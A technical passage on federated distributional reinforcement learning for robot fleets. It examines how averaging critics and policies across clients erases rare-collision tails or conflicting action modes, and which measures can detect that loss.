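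A server also has more than two networks to align. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) reports that aligning two networks to a common third one left a larger barrier between them than aligning them directly, though this barrier shrank as the networks became wider.

More flexible alignment works better. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) rotate and rescale the internal representations of both networks, training these changes to reduce the loss of networks interpolated between the two. They report near-zero loss barriers for language models with 160 million parameters and small ones for models with billions. A federated server could match weights without any data, but it would need data to compute the loss for this training.

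Another approach is to prevent the mismatch. Bürgin and colleagues analyse networks in which some weights are fixed at the same values in every run, so that a given feature requires smaller weights in one unit than in another. Training then tends to put the feature in the same unit every time. This can fail if the inputs are highly correlated, because a unit that receives no input from one pixel can often reconstruct its value from other pixels.

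None of these results comes from a critic. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) note in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* that evidence for low-loss paths between trained networks came largely from classifiers, and they add evidence from an image generator and a model that matches images to text. Their paths are not straight lines, so even these results don't show that averaging the weights would work.

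### Shrinking activations

Alignment alone was not enough for deep networks, and Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022) found a reason in *REPAIR*. They measured how much each hidden unit's activation varies across inputs. In averaged networks this variance was too small, and it shrank with every layer. By the end of a 35-layer network it was almost zero, so the last layers responded nearly the same way to every image. Jordan and colleagues call this variance collapse.

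The calculation for the first layer is short. A unit in the averaged network outputs, before its ReLU, the mean of the two original units' values. If those have equal variance σ² and correlation ρ, the mean has variance

$$\frac{1+\rho}{2}\,\sigma^2 .$$

Even the best-matched pairs typically had a correlation of only about 0.4, so averaging a pair leaves 70% of the variance. For $n$ clients with correlation $\rho$, the remaining fraction is $(1+(n-1)\rho)/n$, or 46% for ten clients at the same correlation. Averaging finished predictions also reduces variance if they are imperfectly correlated, but it does so only once, while averaging networks can reduce variance at every layer.

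REPAIR rescales and shifts each unit in the averaged network so that the mean and standard deviation of its activations match the average of those in the original networks. For a 50-layer image classifier, this cut the barrier from 76% to 20%. The correction needs activation statistics from real inputs, which a federated server doesn't have unless the clients compute and send them.

Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, found that image classifiers 16 to 32 times the normal width can do without alignment. Averages of two independent networks came within about 0.5 to 2.7 percentage points of the originals' accuracy. In sufficiently wide networks, the output after $L$ layers was approximately

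$$f_L(\text{average}) \approx \lambda^L f_L(\theta_A) + (1-\lambda)^L f_L(\theta_B),$$

where λ is now A's share. With equal shares and three layers, each client's output counts for an eighth. That is harmless in a classifier, because shrinking all the scores by the same factor leaves the highest score highest.

Shrinking outputs by a factor of four would matter a great deal in a critic, though Ito and colleagues did not test one. If both clients' quantile critics had a lowest output of −90, the averaged critic's would be −22.5, which understates the risk. A categorical critic could instead overstate it. If the only possible outcomes were a collision and a safe return, dividing the critic's scores by four would raise a collision probability of 0.1% to about 15%. A single scaling factor could correct both errors, and Ito and colleagues fitted one for their classifiers on part of the test data.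 Rescaling cannot fix the problem caused by unequal client weights. With shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the coefficients after three layers are 0.729 and 0.001, so the smaller client has almost no influence on the prediction.

### Restarting from common weights

In every FedAvg round, all clients start from the same parameters, so unit 17 has the same role in every client's network when the round begins. *The Non-Local Model Merging Problem* (Sharma, Roy and Dziugaite, 2024) shows how much a shared starting point helps in image models. Networks fine-tuned from one pretrained model stayed in a region of parameter space where averages perform well, but those fine-tuned from different pretrained models did not, and reordering their units closed only part of the gap.

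We can see why from a Taylor expansion. Let client $i$ end the round at $\theta_0+\delta_i$, and let $\bar\delta$ be the weighted mean of the changes. If the network's output is smooth in its parameters, with second-derivative matrix $H$ at $\theta_0$, then

$$\sum_i w_i f(\theta_0+\delta_i) - f(\theta_0+\bar\delta) \approx \tfrac12\sum_i w_i\,(\delta_i-\bar\delta)^\top H\,(\delta_i-\bar\delta).$$

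The first-order terms cancel. For small changes, then, averaging parameters does nearly average predictions, and the error grows with the square of the distance between clients. As an example, take a unit with weight 1 in and weight 1 out. If one client moves both weights to 1.1 and another moves both to 0.9, the mean of their outputs for an input of 1 is (1.21 + 0.81)/2 = 1.01, while the averaged network outputs 1. If they move to 1.5 and 0.5 instead, the figures are 1.25 and 1. The clients have drifted five times as far, and the error is 25 times as large. (ReLU networks have kinks where units switch on or off, so for them the formula is only a guide.)

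More local steps give the clients more time to drift apart, and differences between their environments make them drift in consistently different directions. If the environments are identical, only random noise separates the clients, and the distance between them grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. If the environments differ, the distance grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Because the averaging error grows roughly with the square of the distance, doubling the local steps doubles the error in the first case and quadruples it in the second. These are rough estimates for small steps early in a round. Millard and colleagues measured how far the outputs of distributional critics drift, and the discussion of their method below gives the results.

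Language models tolerate long rounds well. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) trained a 150-million-parameter model on eight groups of machines, which combined their weight changes every 500 steps and restarted from common weights. The model reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error on text) of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for conventional training with the same data and computation. Lengthening the round from 50 to 1,000 steps raised perplexity by only 2.9%, and giving the groups different kinds of text did little harm. But the server passed the average change to a second optimiser with momentum, and plain FedAvg, which simply adopts the average, performed poorly.

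Different text collections also conflict less than different warehouses can, because a model that can tell a recipe from a legal contract can learn to continue both. In the earlier example, the shortcut looks the same at all three warehouses but its returns differ, so no single prediction is right for all of them.

Restarting clients from the same parameters also doesn't preserve the tail of the return distribution. At best, it makes an averaged neural network behave like an averaged linear critic, which already understates rare disasters.

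### FedQHD and exact averages

*FedQHD* (Hou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by training only the last layer of the critic. A fixed encoder turns each state into a long list of features, such as cosines of random combinations of the robot's position and speed. Each action has its own trainable weights for these features. The critic's prediction is linear in these weights, even though it can be a complicated function of the state. If all clients have the same encoder, averaging their weights therefore averages their predictions exactly.

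Clients with different encoders may have weight lists of different lengths, which a server cannot average. FedQHD averages their predictions instead:

1. The server chooses $m$ anchor states, which in the experiments come from random trial runs.
2. Each client reports its predicted return for every action in every anchor state.
3. The server averages these numbers.
4. Each client fits its own weights to the averages by ridge regression, a least-squares fit with a penalty on large weights.

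If $X_i$ contains client $i$'s features for the anchor states, $\bar Q$ the averaged predictions and β the size of the penalty, the new weights are

$$W_i = (X_i^\top X_i+\beta I)^{-1}X_i^\top \bar Q .$$

Hou and colleagues tested the method with five clients on four standard control tasks, averaging after every 50 local episodes. The comparison includes deep Q-networks (DQNs), which are ordinary neural networks that estimate expected returns. The scores are mean returns over the last 100 of 600 episodes, averaged over three runs.

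| Method | CartPole | Acrobot | LunarLander | MountainCar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedQHD, same encoder | 466.3 | −105.0 | 224.1 | −143.7 |
| DQN with parameter averaging | 120.8 | −85.3 | 200.9 | −167.8 |
| DQN trained on pooled data | 139.1 | −75.3 | 183.5 | −125.7 |
| FedQHD, different encoders | 351.1 | −102.5 | 101.5 | −162.3 |
| DQN trained to match averaged predictions, different-encoder test | 149.4 | −89.2 | 131.4 | −174.3 |

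FedQHD was the best federated method in five of the eight comparisons. It was also faster, taking 7.8 minutes on CartPole with a shared encoder, compared with 25.9 for the DQN with parameter averaging. But FedQHD's large lead on CartPole is weak evidence about averaging, because the DQN trained on pooled data, without averaging, scored only 139.1. Another baseline cuts all clients' weight lists to the shortest length and then averages them. With equal encoders nothing is cut, so this baseline should match FedQHD, but it scored 230.8 on CartPole, and the described setup does not explain the difference.

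The DQN rows are also some of the few direct results on averaging neural critics. Averaging lowered the DQN's return somewhat on three tasks, most clearly on MountainCar, but on LunarLander the averaged version did better than the pooled one. Common restarts may therefore have kept these networks fairly close together. But all five clients faced the same task, so the experiment doesn't test environment heterogeneity.

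Using anchor states also introduces a risk. After the ridge regression, a client's prediction for a state depends on how similar the state's features are to those of the anchors. If they have almost nothing in common, the prediction is near zero, whatever the client had learned. For example, if a client had assigned a return of −90 to a collision and none of the random trial runs came near it, the client could lose that estimate even if every other client agreed with it. Hou and colleagues recommend at least as many anchors as features, and in their CartPole tests with 512 features, the error fell steeply until there were 512 anchors. But their main experiments with different encoders used only 200 anchors for 500 to 10,000 features.

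Even with perfect anchors, FedQHD averages expected returns, so its shared critic does not represent the tail of the return distribution. A similar critic with one linear output per quantile level would give the quantile average, which weakens the tail.

### Forgetting rare events between rounds

The averaged critic also affects what clients learn next. In FedQHD with a shared encoder, as is common in such methods, the averaged weights replace both the client's critic and the copy that supplies its Bellman targets, the values towards which it trains its predictions. The client's targets therefore contain the averaging error even though it trains on its own experience. For example, suppose a robot at the third warehouse is one step before the shortcut, with a reward of −1 for the step and γ = 0.9. The client's own quantile critic would give a lowest target of −1 + 0.9 × (−90) = −82. The averaged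 critic, whose lowest output is −23.3, gives −1 + 0.9 × (−23.3) ≈ −22.

The client needs to learn from another collision to correct the error. For example, if a collision happens in 1% of episodes and a round has 50 episodes, as in Hou and colleagues' experiments, about 60% of rounds contain no collision (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605).

The prediction can fade quickly in rounds without a collision, even if one collision is enough for the third client to relearn the correct value of −90 and the client otherwise keeps whatever value it received. Suppose the two safe clients return to 10 in every round and the server averages outputs exactly. The shared lowest output is then −23.3 after a round with a collision, −1.1 after one round without a collision, and 6.3 after two. The probability of two rounds in a row without a collision is 37%. With ten equally weighted clients, nine of them safe, the output would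 be 0 after the round with the collision and 9 after the next round without one.

Learning to avoid danger could make this worse. When the critic predicts collisions correctly, a cautious policy stops using the shortcut, so the client gathers no new collision data. Averaging then weakens the prediction until the robots return to the shortcut, and the client would have to relearn the risk from another collision.

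A replay buffer interrupts this cycle. It stores past transitions (state, action, reward and next state) and mixes them into later training, so the client can relearn from an old collision without having a new one. How much this helps depends on the buffer's size. Hou and colleagues' buffers hold 10,000 transitions per client. If an episode lasts 200 steps, that is 50 episodes, or one round, so the chance of having no collision to learn from stays near 60%. A buffer covering 500 episodes would contain no collision only 0.7% of the time.

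Even a stored collision can have little effect at first. If it is one of 10,000 transitions and the client trains on random batches of 64, it appears in about one batch in 160. The buffer stores the collision's reward but not the correct values of the states that lead to it. The client computes new targets for those states from its current critic, so the correction has to spread back through them, one step at a time in the simplest methods.

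Replay also does not change the server's averaging rule. If the third client relearned −90 in every round, the shared lowest output would stay at −23.3 instead of rising towards 10.

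## Averaging policies whose good actions differ

When a server averages policies instead of critics, it changes what the robots do, and the shared policy can favour an action that every client has learned to avoid. Suppose a robot drives towards a pillar in the middle of an aisle. Passing the pillar on either side gives a return of 10, and hitting it gives −90. Warehouses A and B have identical aisles and pillars, but by chance A's robots have learned to pass on the left and B's on the right.

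### Gaussian policies

Gaussian policies are a common choice for continuous actions such as a steering angle. The network outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and the robot draws its action from the normal distribution they define. Suppose −1 is a swerve to the left, +1 is a swerve to the right, and any value between −0.5 and 0.5 hits the pillar. A's policy has mean −1, B's has mean +1, and both have a standard deviation of 0.2. Each client hits the pillar on 0.6% of trips.

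If averaging the parameters averages the outputs, the shared policy's steering has mean 0, which is straight ahead, and standard deviation 0.2. It hits the pillar on 98.8% of trips.

A mixture would keep the collision rate at 0.6%, because the robot would draw a client at random and then an action from that client's policy. But a Gaussian policy has only one peak and can't represent this mixture, so the server would have to send out both models. In *FedGuide*, He and Joshi (2026) similarly warn that more flexible models of robot behaviour can represent several good actions, but averaging them directly can still put probability between the clients' modes, on actions that no client's data supports.

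Even a mixture can fail if the swerve takes more than one step. Suppose the robot needs two half-swerves in the same direction and draws a new client for each. If the two policies still disagree after the first half-swerve, then half the time the robot will steer once to the left and once to the right and hit the pillar. To avoid this, the robot can draw a client once and follow that client's policy until it is past the pillar.

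### Softmax policies

With a short list of possible actions, a softmax policy gives each one a score and turns the scores into probabilities, as a categorical critic does for return values. Averaging the scores therefore gives the log-probability average:

| Policy | Left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client A | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Client B | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Mixture | 0.455 | 0.09 | 0.455 |
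| Average of softmax scores | 0.339 | 0.322 | 0.339 |

Both clients go straight 9% of the time, but the shared policy does so 32% of the time. The geometric mean of 0.90 and 0.01 is only 0.095, so the value for each swerve is far below the 0.90 that one client gives it, while the value for going straight stays at 0.09. Rescaling the three values to sum to 1 then more than triples each of them.

The result can be worse if each client is less likely to swerve the other's way. Suppose each still swerves its own way 90% of the time, but goes straight 9.99% of the time and swerves the other's way 0.01% of the time. The shared policy then goes straight 84% of the time.

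### Two good actions and two possible returns

A policy can be multimodal even when its returns are not. A robot that passes the pillar on the left half the time and on the right half the time has two action modes, but its return is always 10. The risky shortcut, by contrast, is a single action with two possible returns.

Averaging can turn the first kind of variety into a tail of very low returns. In the Gaussian example, each client's CVaR at α = 10% is 3.8, because collisions make up only a small part of its worst tenth of returns. The shared policy's CVaR is −90. The server did not lose information about this tail, because neither client's return distribution had one like it.

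A shared critic doesn't reveal the new tail either. Each client's critic predicts the return of that client's own policy, which is nearly always 10. Even if the server combines the two critics perfectly, they still predict 10, because neither client has run the averaged policy. A critic that takes the action as an input could predict a low return for going straight, but only if some robot had tried it. If A has made 50 trips past the pillar, the chance that none of them ended in a collision is 73%.

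Further training can repair this damage. The averaged softmax policy has an expected return of −22. Going straight gives −90 and swerving either way gives 10, so both clients' next policy updates make going straight less likely. But the robots learn this by colliding, at first on about a third of their trips. If a server merges finished policies once and deploys the result, there is no further training to correct the merged policy.

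### When the best common policy has to be random

So far, the clients have had the same environment and different habits. If their environments also differ, there may be no good deterministic policy for them to share. Labbi, Mangold and colleagues (2026), in *On Global Convergence Rates for Federated Softmax Policy Gradient under Heterogeneous Environments*, prove this for policies that maximize the average over clients of the expected return,

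$$J(\pi)=\frac1M\sum_{c=1}^M J_c(\pi),$$

where $M$ is the number of clients and $J_c(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy π at client $c$.

The counterexample is equivalent to a robot facing a closed door with two buttons, X and Y. Only X opens the door at client 1, and only Y opens it at client 2. The other button does nothing. Once through the door, the robot receives a reward of 10 at every step forever. The discount factor is 0.9.

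If both robots always press X, client 1 gets through the door after one step and earns 10(0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 90. Client 2 never gets through and earns 0, so the average is 45. Always pressing Y gives the same average.

Now let both robots press the correct button with probability $p$ at each step. The return $V$ satisfies

$$V = 0.9\,\big[\,100p + (1-p)V\,\big],\qquad\text{so}\qquad V=\frac{90p}{0.1+0.9p}.$$

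A shared policy that presses X with probability $p$ presses Y with probability $1-p$. Since $V$ rises more and more slowly as $p$ grows, the average of the two clients' returns is highest at $p=\tfrac12$, where each client's return is 81.8. (The formula printed in the paper gives 73.6 because it omits a factor of one half, but the conclusion is the same.)

A policy that changes over time can do even better. If both robots press X first and Y from then on, client 1 earns 90 and client 2 earns 81 one step later, for an average of 85.5. Labbi and colleagues prove the general point with a separate four-state example. In a single environment, some fixed deterministic policy is always optimal, so the policy needs neither randomness nor memory.

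QAvg, which averages tables of expected returns, ends with a deterministic choice in each state, so it can't learn the coin-flip policy. This is a problem only if the transitions differ. Labbi and colleagues show that when clients differ only in their rewards, the federated problem is equivalent to a single environment with the average reward, and a deterministic policy is enough.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

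Labbi and colleagues also study how to find a good shared policy. Their method, FedPG, represents the policy as a table of softmax scores. Each client takes several policy-gradient steps, which make actions with high returns more likely, and the server then averages the clients' scores. This is the same log-probability average that sent a third of the robots into the pillar.

The theorem avoids that failure by requiring the clients to stay very close together within a round. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the learning rate times the number of local steps can be at most about 0.00002. The scores then move by roughly 0.002 per round, whereas client A's scores for left and right in the table above differ by 4.5.

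The main difficulty in the proof is that clients' gradients can cancel. For one client, a small gradient implies a nearly optimal policy, because

$$\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2 \ge 2\mu(\theta)\,\big[J^\star-J(\theta)\big]^2 ,$$

where $J^\star$ is the best achievable return and $\mu(\theta)$ is positive but depends on the policy. The average over clients need not satisfy any such inequality. At the coin flip, client 1 would gain by pressing X more often and client 2 by pressing Y more often, so the two gradients sum to zero. Yet each client is 8.2 below the 90 it could earn with its own policy.

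Labbi and colleagues therefore apply the inequality to each client separately and add a term for how much the clients' gradients disagree. They measure success by the gap between $J(\theta)$ and the average of the clients' own best returns. Part of the gap falls in proportion to one over the number of rounds, and part is sampling noise, which shrinks with more clients. The rest is a heterogeneity floor that more training does not remove. Up to constant factors, its main term is

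$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\mu}}\left[\frac{\varepsilon_P}{(1-\gamma)^3}+\frac{\varepsilon_r}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right].$$

Here $\varepsilon_P$ is the largest difference between two clients' transition probabilities, summed over next states, and $\varepsilon_r$ is the largest difference in their rewards. The constant $\mu$ is below 1 and is a lower bound on $\mu(\theta)$ throughout training.

Some floor is unavoidable, since no fixed policy can close the gap of 8.2 in the door example, but the theorem's floor is much higher. For the earlier pair of warehouses with accident probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3, $\varepsilon_P$ is 0.4, and at γ = 0.9 the first term is at least 400, although no return can exceed 10.

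A second version of the method adds entropy regularization, a reward for keeping the policy random. It needs far fewer rounds than the first version when the target accuracy is tight, and it does not require the assumption that μ stays positive. Instead, the server raises any action probability that falls below a threshold. For the settings of the paper's own five-state experiment, this threshold is below $e^{-600{,}000}$, and the error floor contains one over its square. The theorem shows that the gap vanishes as clients become identical, but it gives no usable estimate of how well a particular fleet will do.

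### An average of expected returns can hide a bad tail

Suppose pressing the wrong button damages the robot, at a cost of 80 each time. The values of $J$ are then:

| Policy | Wrong button is free | Wrong button costs 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Each client always presses its own correct button | 90 | 90 |
| Both always press X | 45 | −355 |
| Both flip a coin at each step | 81.8 | 9.1 |
| Both press X first, then Y | 85.5 | 45.5 |

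Among policies that don't change over time, the coin flip is still the best, and it beats doing nothing, which gives 0. But half the robots damage themselves on the first step, and a quarter do so at least twice. At both clients, the CVaR at α = 25% is about −145, although each client could have earned 90 every time with its own policy. The policy with memory is much safer, with a worst return of 1, because a robot presses the wrong button at most once.

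The theorem concerns only the average of expected returns, so it does not rule out such a tail at any client. The same is true when only rewards differ. In the three-warehouse example, the best shared policy always takes the shortcut instead of a detour worth 5, despite the collisions at the third warehouse.

### Experiments with merged policies

Much of the early evidence that robot policies can be merged comes from *Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Its experiments mainly used imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy an expert's actions, and the policies were deterministic.

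The order of hidden units in a network is arbitrary, so the FLEET-MERGE method reorders them before averaging. Each client searches for the order that gives the lowest imitation error on its own data when its network is blended with the average network in random proportions. The server then averages the reordered networks, and the search repeats. Many of the policies were recurrent networks, whose units also receive their own previous outputs, so the reordering had to be the same at every time step.

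Wang and colleagues tested FLEET-MERGE on Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated manipulation tasks, and on a new simulated benchmark with four families of tool use (wrench, hammer, spatula and knife). In the tool-use tests, five clients had different shares of the tasks, with 50,000 data points for each tool. The scores are averages over ten trials of 30 scenes each. They report that FLEET-MERGE outperformed the baselines by more than 50%. With repeated merging, one shared policy did about as well on the 50 Meta-World tasks as a policy trained on the pooled data.

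These results show that merging can combine skills for different situations, but they don't test what happens when clients prefer different actions in the same situation. A robot could tell from its observations which task it faced, and a deterministic program generated the demonstrations in the tool-use benchmark, so there was little reason for clients' preferred actions to differ in the same situation.

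Pooling the data would not have solved the pillar problem for these policies either, because they are trained to minimise the squared difference between their action and the expert's. With equal numbers of left and right swerves in the data, training minimises $(a+1)^2+(a-1)^2$. The minimum is at $a=0$, which leads straight into the pillar, so a deterministic policy trained this way averages the actions even without a server.

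Wang and colleagues also ran a small reinforcement learning test. Five clients trained on CartPole, a simulated pole-balancing task, and the server used plain parameter averaging after 10 to 1,000 episodes. The merged policy outperformed the average individual policy, but the five environments differed only in their random seeds.

The 2026 experiments by Labbi and colleagues include clients whose good actions conflict. In one test with four actions, the first two lead some clients to a permanent reward and leave the others where they are, while the last two do the reverse. A second test adds a similar conflict to a 3×3 grid world. In both, FedPG achieved a higher average return than federated Q-learning. This supports the theory, but the environments closely follow the counterexample, so they don't show how often real fleets face such a conflict. The plots show only the average return across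 clients, not the worst-off client's return.

### Sharing critics but not policies

One way to avoid the pillar collision is to keep every policy at its own client and average only the critics. A's robots continue to pass on the left and B's on the right. Clients also no longer need a common policy, so in the door example each could press its own button. (He and Joshi go further and keep both policies and critics local.)

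The earlier examples imply that how well this works depends on the kind of critic. Suppose the clients at the door share a critic that predicts the return of each action. For client 1, X is worth 90 and Y is worth 81, because pressing Y wastes a step before the robot presses X. For client 2, the values are reversed. The averaged critic gives both buttons 85.5, so neither client can learn from it which button to press.

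A critic that predicts only the value of a state does better here. Both clients agree that standing at the door is worth 90 and being beyond it is worth 100. Client 1 can compare buttons with the one-step advantage,

$$\hat A = r+\gamma V(s')-V(s),$$

where $r$ is the reward the client has just received and $s'$ the state it has just reached. For X this is 0 + 0.9 × 100 − 90 = 0, and for Y it is 0 + 0.9 × 90 − 90 = −9. The client's own environment supplies $r$ and $s'$, so averaging doesn't affect them.

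But the averaged critic can still misestimate the return after $s'$. At the third warehouse, with γ close to 1, the shared critic values every point inside the shortcut at 6.67 instead of 0, so the one-step advantage is higher for the shortcut than for a detour worth 5.

Looking further ahead reduces this error. He and Joshi use a standard formula, generalized advantage estimation, which adds up later one-step terms with declining weights:

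$$\hat A_t=\sum_{\ell\ge0}(\gamma\lambda)^\ell\,\big[r_{t+\ell}+\gamma V(s_{t+\ell+1})-V(s_{t+\ell})\big].$$

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, only the one-step advantage remains. At λ = 1, all the critic's predictions cancel except $V(s_t)$, which is the same for every action. The comparison between actions then depends only on the rewards the client receives, though it is noisier.

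Suppose the collisions at the third warehouse happen $n$ steps after the robot enters the shortcut. Without the $V(s_t)$ term, the expected advantage is 6.67(1 − λⁿ) for the shortcut and 5 for the detour. With λ = 0.95, the client's policy correctly learns to take the detour if the collisions are at most 27 steps away. From 28 steps on, the shared critic's error outweighs the client's own experience, and the policy learns to take the shortcut.

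A risk-averse policy that takes its CVaR estimates directly from the shared critic doesn't get this correction. In the earlier example with one risky warehouse among 100, averaging the quantile critics hides the disaster, so a robot at the risky site would choose the shortcut over a detour worth 5 at any α.

Critics can also differ because they evaluate different local policies. Even in two identical warehouses, if one policy takes a detour worth 5 from a junction and the other takes a shortcut worth 10, their critics value the junction at 5 and 10. The average, 7.5, is wrong for both policies.

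The opposite arrangement shares policies and keeps critics local. The third warehouse's critic then keeps its prediction of −90 and can steer the policy away from the shortcut during local training. But the server averages the policies again at the end of the round, and the two safe clients' policies move the result back towards the shortcut. The local critic protects the robots only if the client is allowed to deploy its own version of the policy.

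Sharing only critics also has a drawback. A client with little data, or a new warehouse with none, receives predictions of returns but no policy to start from, so its robots must learn for themselves how to get past the pillar.

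## How to detect that modes or tails have been lost

A client can measure what averaging did to its critic, because it has its own model, receives the averaged one and can still collect returns from its own environment. It needs a probe set, a fixed list of state-action pairs that is the same for every client and every round. At each pair, the client compares three return distributions:

1. $Q_i$, which its own critic predicts just before the upload.
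2. $\bar Q$, which the averaged critic predicts.
3. $G_1,\dots,G_n$, the returns that it obtains by starting from the pair $n$ times and then following a fixed policy.

If a client's predictions before averaging differ from the realised returns, that error existed before averaging. If they differ from the predictions after averaging, then averaging caused the change, and only the realised returns can show whether it was a loss or an improvement. For example, suppose a client with the risky shortcut has made seven trips without a collision, and its critic predicts a return of 10. Averaging with neighbours that have more data on the shortcut moves that prediction closer to the truth.

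A tail can disappear unnoticed if no pair leads to it. Hou and colleagues' anchor states come from random trial runs, which may never get near a collision. Groom, Darvariu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, chose pairs more deliberately when they compared critics on a simulated robotics task. From 20 runs, they took the ten pairs leading up to each change in reward and one more from every 50 steps, for a total of 1,578 pairs. Warehouses could likewise include the steps before known collisions. Sharing a list of real pairs would reveal where a client's accidents had happened, but using pairs from a simulator avoids this.

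### Freezing the policy

Every policy has its own return distribution, so a critic that is accurate for one policy can look wrong when compared with returns from another. Groom and colleagues point out this flaw in some earlier evaluations, where each critic was trained alongside its own improving policy but then compared with returns from a separate reference policy. A critic that correctly predicted low returns for a poor policy would have scored badly.

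In their own test, they train a policy for a million steps and freeze it, then train every critic to predict its returns. For each state-action probe pair, they restore the simulator to the state, take the action and follow the frozen policy to the end of the episode. They do this 200 times per pair, for a total of 315,600 runs of up to 688 steps each, which is feasible in a simulator but not with real robots.

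To diagnose the averaging rule in a federated system, all clients can evaluate the same frozen policy. If they used separate policies, their critics could differ even in identical warehouses. Before deployment, however, each client should repeat the test with the policy its robots will use.

Comparing the shared critic with last round's version takes less work, but it can't distinguish learning from lost information. Suppose robots learn to brake at a blind corner and the collision probability falls from 10% to 2%. A correct critic's predictions then change a great deal without losing any information. A critic that always predicts 10 shows no change, whatever happens at the corner. The output drift that Millard and colleagues report is one such comparison, which sums the absolute changes in a critic's outputs between rounds and averages the sums over the probe states. For a quantile critic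 with $K$ ordered outputs, that equals $K$ times the average Wasserstein distance between the two rounds' predictions, so it also grows with the number of outputs.

### Six measures

The Wasserstein distance between the averaged critic's return distribution and the realised returns responds to any difference in shape, including lost modes and tails. But a rare disaster adds little to the distance, which also doesn't show whether the critic has the disaster's probability or its severity wrong. Even a perfect critic has a positive distance, because the realised returns are a random sample. At the third warehouse, where there is a 10% chance of a return of −90, a perfect critic's distance would average about 1.7 over samples of 200 trips.

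How the distances are combined over the probe set also matters. Groom and colleagues use the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the results. This gives a stable ranking of critics, but if fewer than a quarter of the pairs are dangerous, it can leave out all of them. For safety, the largest distance over the probe set is the better choice, and Millard and colleagues use it in their stability theorem.

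The CVaR gap looks only at the tail:

$$\Delta_\alpha=\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\bar Q)-\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\hat G).$$

Here $\hat G$ is the distribution of the realised returns. A positive gap means that the critic overestimates the average return in the worst fraction α of outcomes. CVaR combines probability and severity in one number, so errors in the two can offset each other at a particular α. The gap is therefore worth computing at several values of α.

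A coverage test counts how often returns fall below a predicted quantile:

$$c(u)=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n \mathbf 1\big[G_j<\bar Q(u)\big].$$

For continuous returns, $c(u)$ should be close to $u$. When individual return values have positive probability, $c(u)$ may be lower, but it should not exceed $u$ by more than sampling noise. The test detects predictions that are too optimistic at a given level, but it treats a return one point below the predicted quantile the same as one a thousand points below. A variant compares the predicted and realised probabilities that the return falls below a fixed threshold, such as 0.

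A calibration histogram checks all levels at once. For each realised return, the client looks up its position in the predicted distribution:

$$U_j=\bar F(G_j^-)+V_j\big[\bar F(G_j)-\bar F(G_j^-)\big].$$

Here $\bar F(x)$ is the predicted probability of a return of $x$ or less, $\bar F(x^-)$ is the probability of a return strictly below $x$, and $V_j$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that spreads out ties. If the predictions are correct, the $U_j$ are uniform and the histogram is flat. Too many values in the lowest bin mean that bad outcomes are more common or worse than the critic predicts. Like the coverage test, the histogram does not show how far returns fall from the predictions, and wide bins can hide an error entirely.

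A test for several modes can use the dip statistic, which is the largest vertical gap between a cumulative distribution $F$ and the nearest distribution with a single mode:

$$D=\min_{U\ \text{unimodal}}\ \max_x\,|F(x)-U(x)|.$$

For two narrow, well-separated clusters, $D$ is half the probability of the smaller one. It reveals that a critic has merged two clusters, but it does not measure how far apart they are. It also needs many returns to detect rare events. With $n$ returns, the usual 5% test requires a dip of roughly $0.47/\sqrt n$, so finding a cluster with probability 10% takes about 90 returns. Finding one with probability 1% takes about 9,000, by which time the robots would have had about 90 collisions.

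The last measure compares clients with each other. If we pool all the clients' predicted returns, part of the variance comes from differences between clients. The standard version of this measure counts only differences between their means, $\sum_i w_i(m_i-\bar m)^2$. In the three-warehouse example, the means are 10, 10 and 0, and this part is 22 out of a total variance of 322, or 7%, which makes the clients look nearly alike.

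Comparing the clients at every probability level gives a very different answer. Expanding the square shows that

$$\int_0^1\sum_i w_i\big(Q_i(u)-\bar Q(u)\big)^2du=\text{Var}(\text{mixture})-\text{Var}(\text{quantile average}),$$

when $\bar Q$ is the quantile average, because the mixture and the quantile average have the same mean. In the example, the right-hand side is 322 − 100 = 222, or 69% of the total. This is exactly the variance that quantile averaging removes. A high share is a warning that the clients disagree, but it needs no realised returns and so can't say which client is right. Aisles of different lengths also raise it, although they may be harmless.

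### The measures applied to the third warehouse

The table shows each measure's value at the third warehouse under the averaging rules discussed earlier, calculated directly and assuming enough trips to ignore sampling noise. For the log-probability average, we again assume that the safe clients give −90 a probability of 0.1%.

| Critic | Wasserstein distance from realised returns | CVaR gap at 5% | Predicted probability of a return below 0 (realised: 10%) | Lowest of ten histogram bins (correct: 10%) | Dip (realised: 0.05) |
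|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third client's own critic | 0 | 0 | 10% | 10% | 0.05 |
| Quantile average | 6.7 | 66.7 | 10% | 10% | 0.05 |
| Mixture average | 6.7 | 33.3 | 3.3% | 16% | 0.017 |
| Log-probability average | 9.5 | 90.4 | 0.5% | 19% | 0.002 |
| Median rule | 10 | 100 | 0% | 19% | 0 |

The quantile average passes three of the five tests because its predicted frequency, histogram and dip match those of a correct critic. Only the measures that depend on distance show that its severity is wrong (−23.3 instead of −90). The mixture fails on frequency instead, and its Wasserstein distance is also 6.7. Its CVaR gap at α = 1% is zero because the worst 1% of its returns are all −90.

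Finer levels can also expose the quantile average. With twenty histogram bins instead of ten, the lowest bin holds 10% of the returns rather than 5%, and the next bin is empty. The coverage test at the 5% level also fails, because 10% of returns fall below the predicted quantile of −23.3. But it fails in the same way for the other three shared critics in the table, whose predicted 5% quantile is 10, so it doesn't identify the fault. At the 10% level, all four pass, even the median rule, which predicts no collisions.

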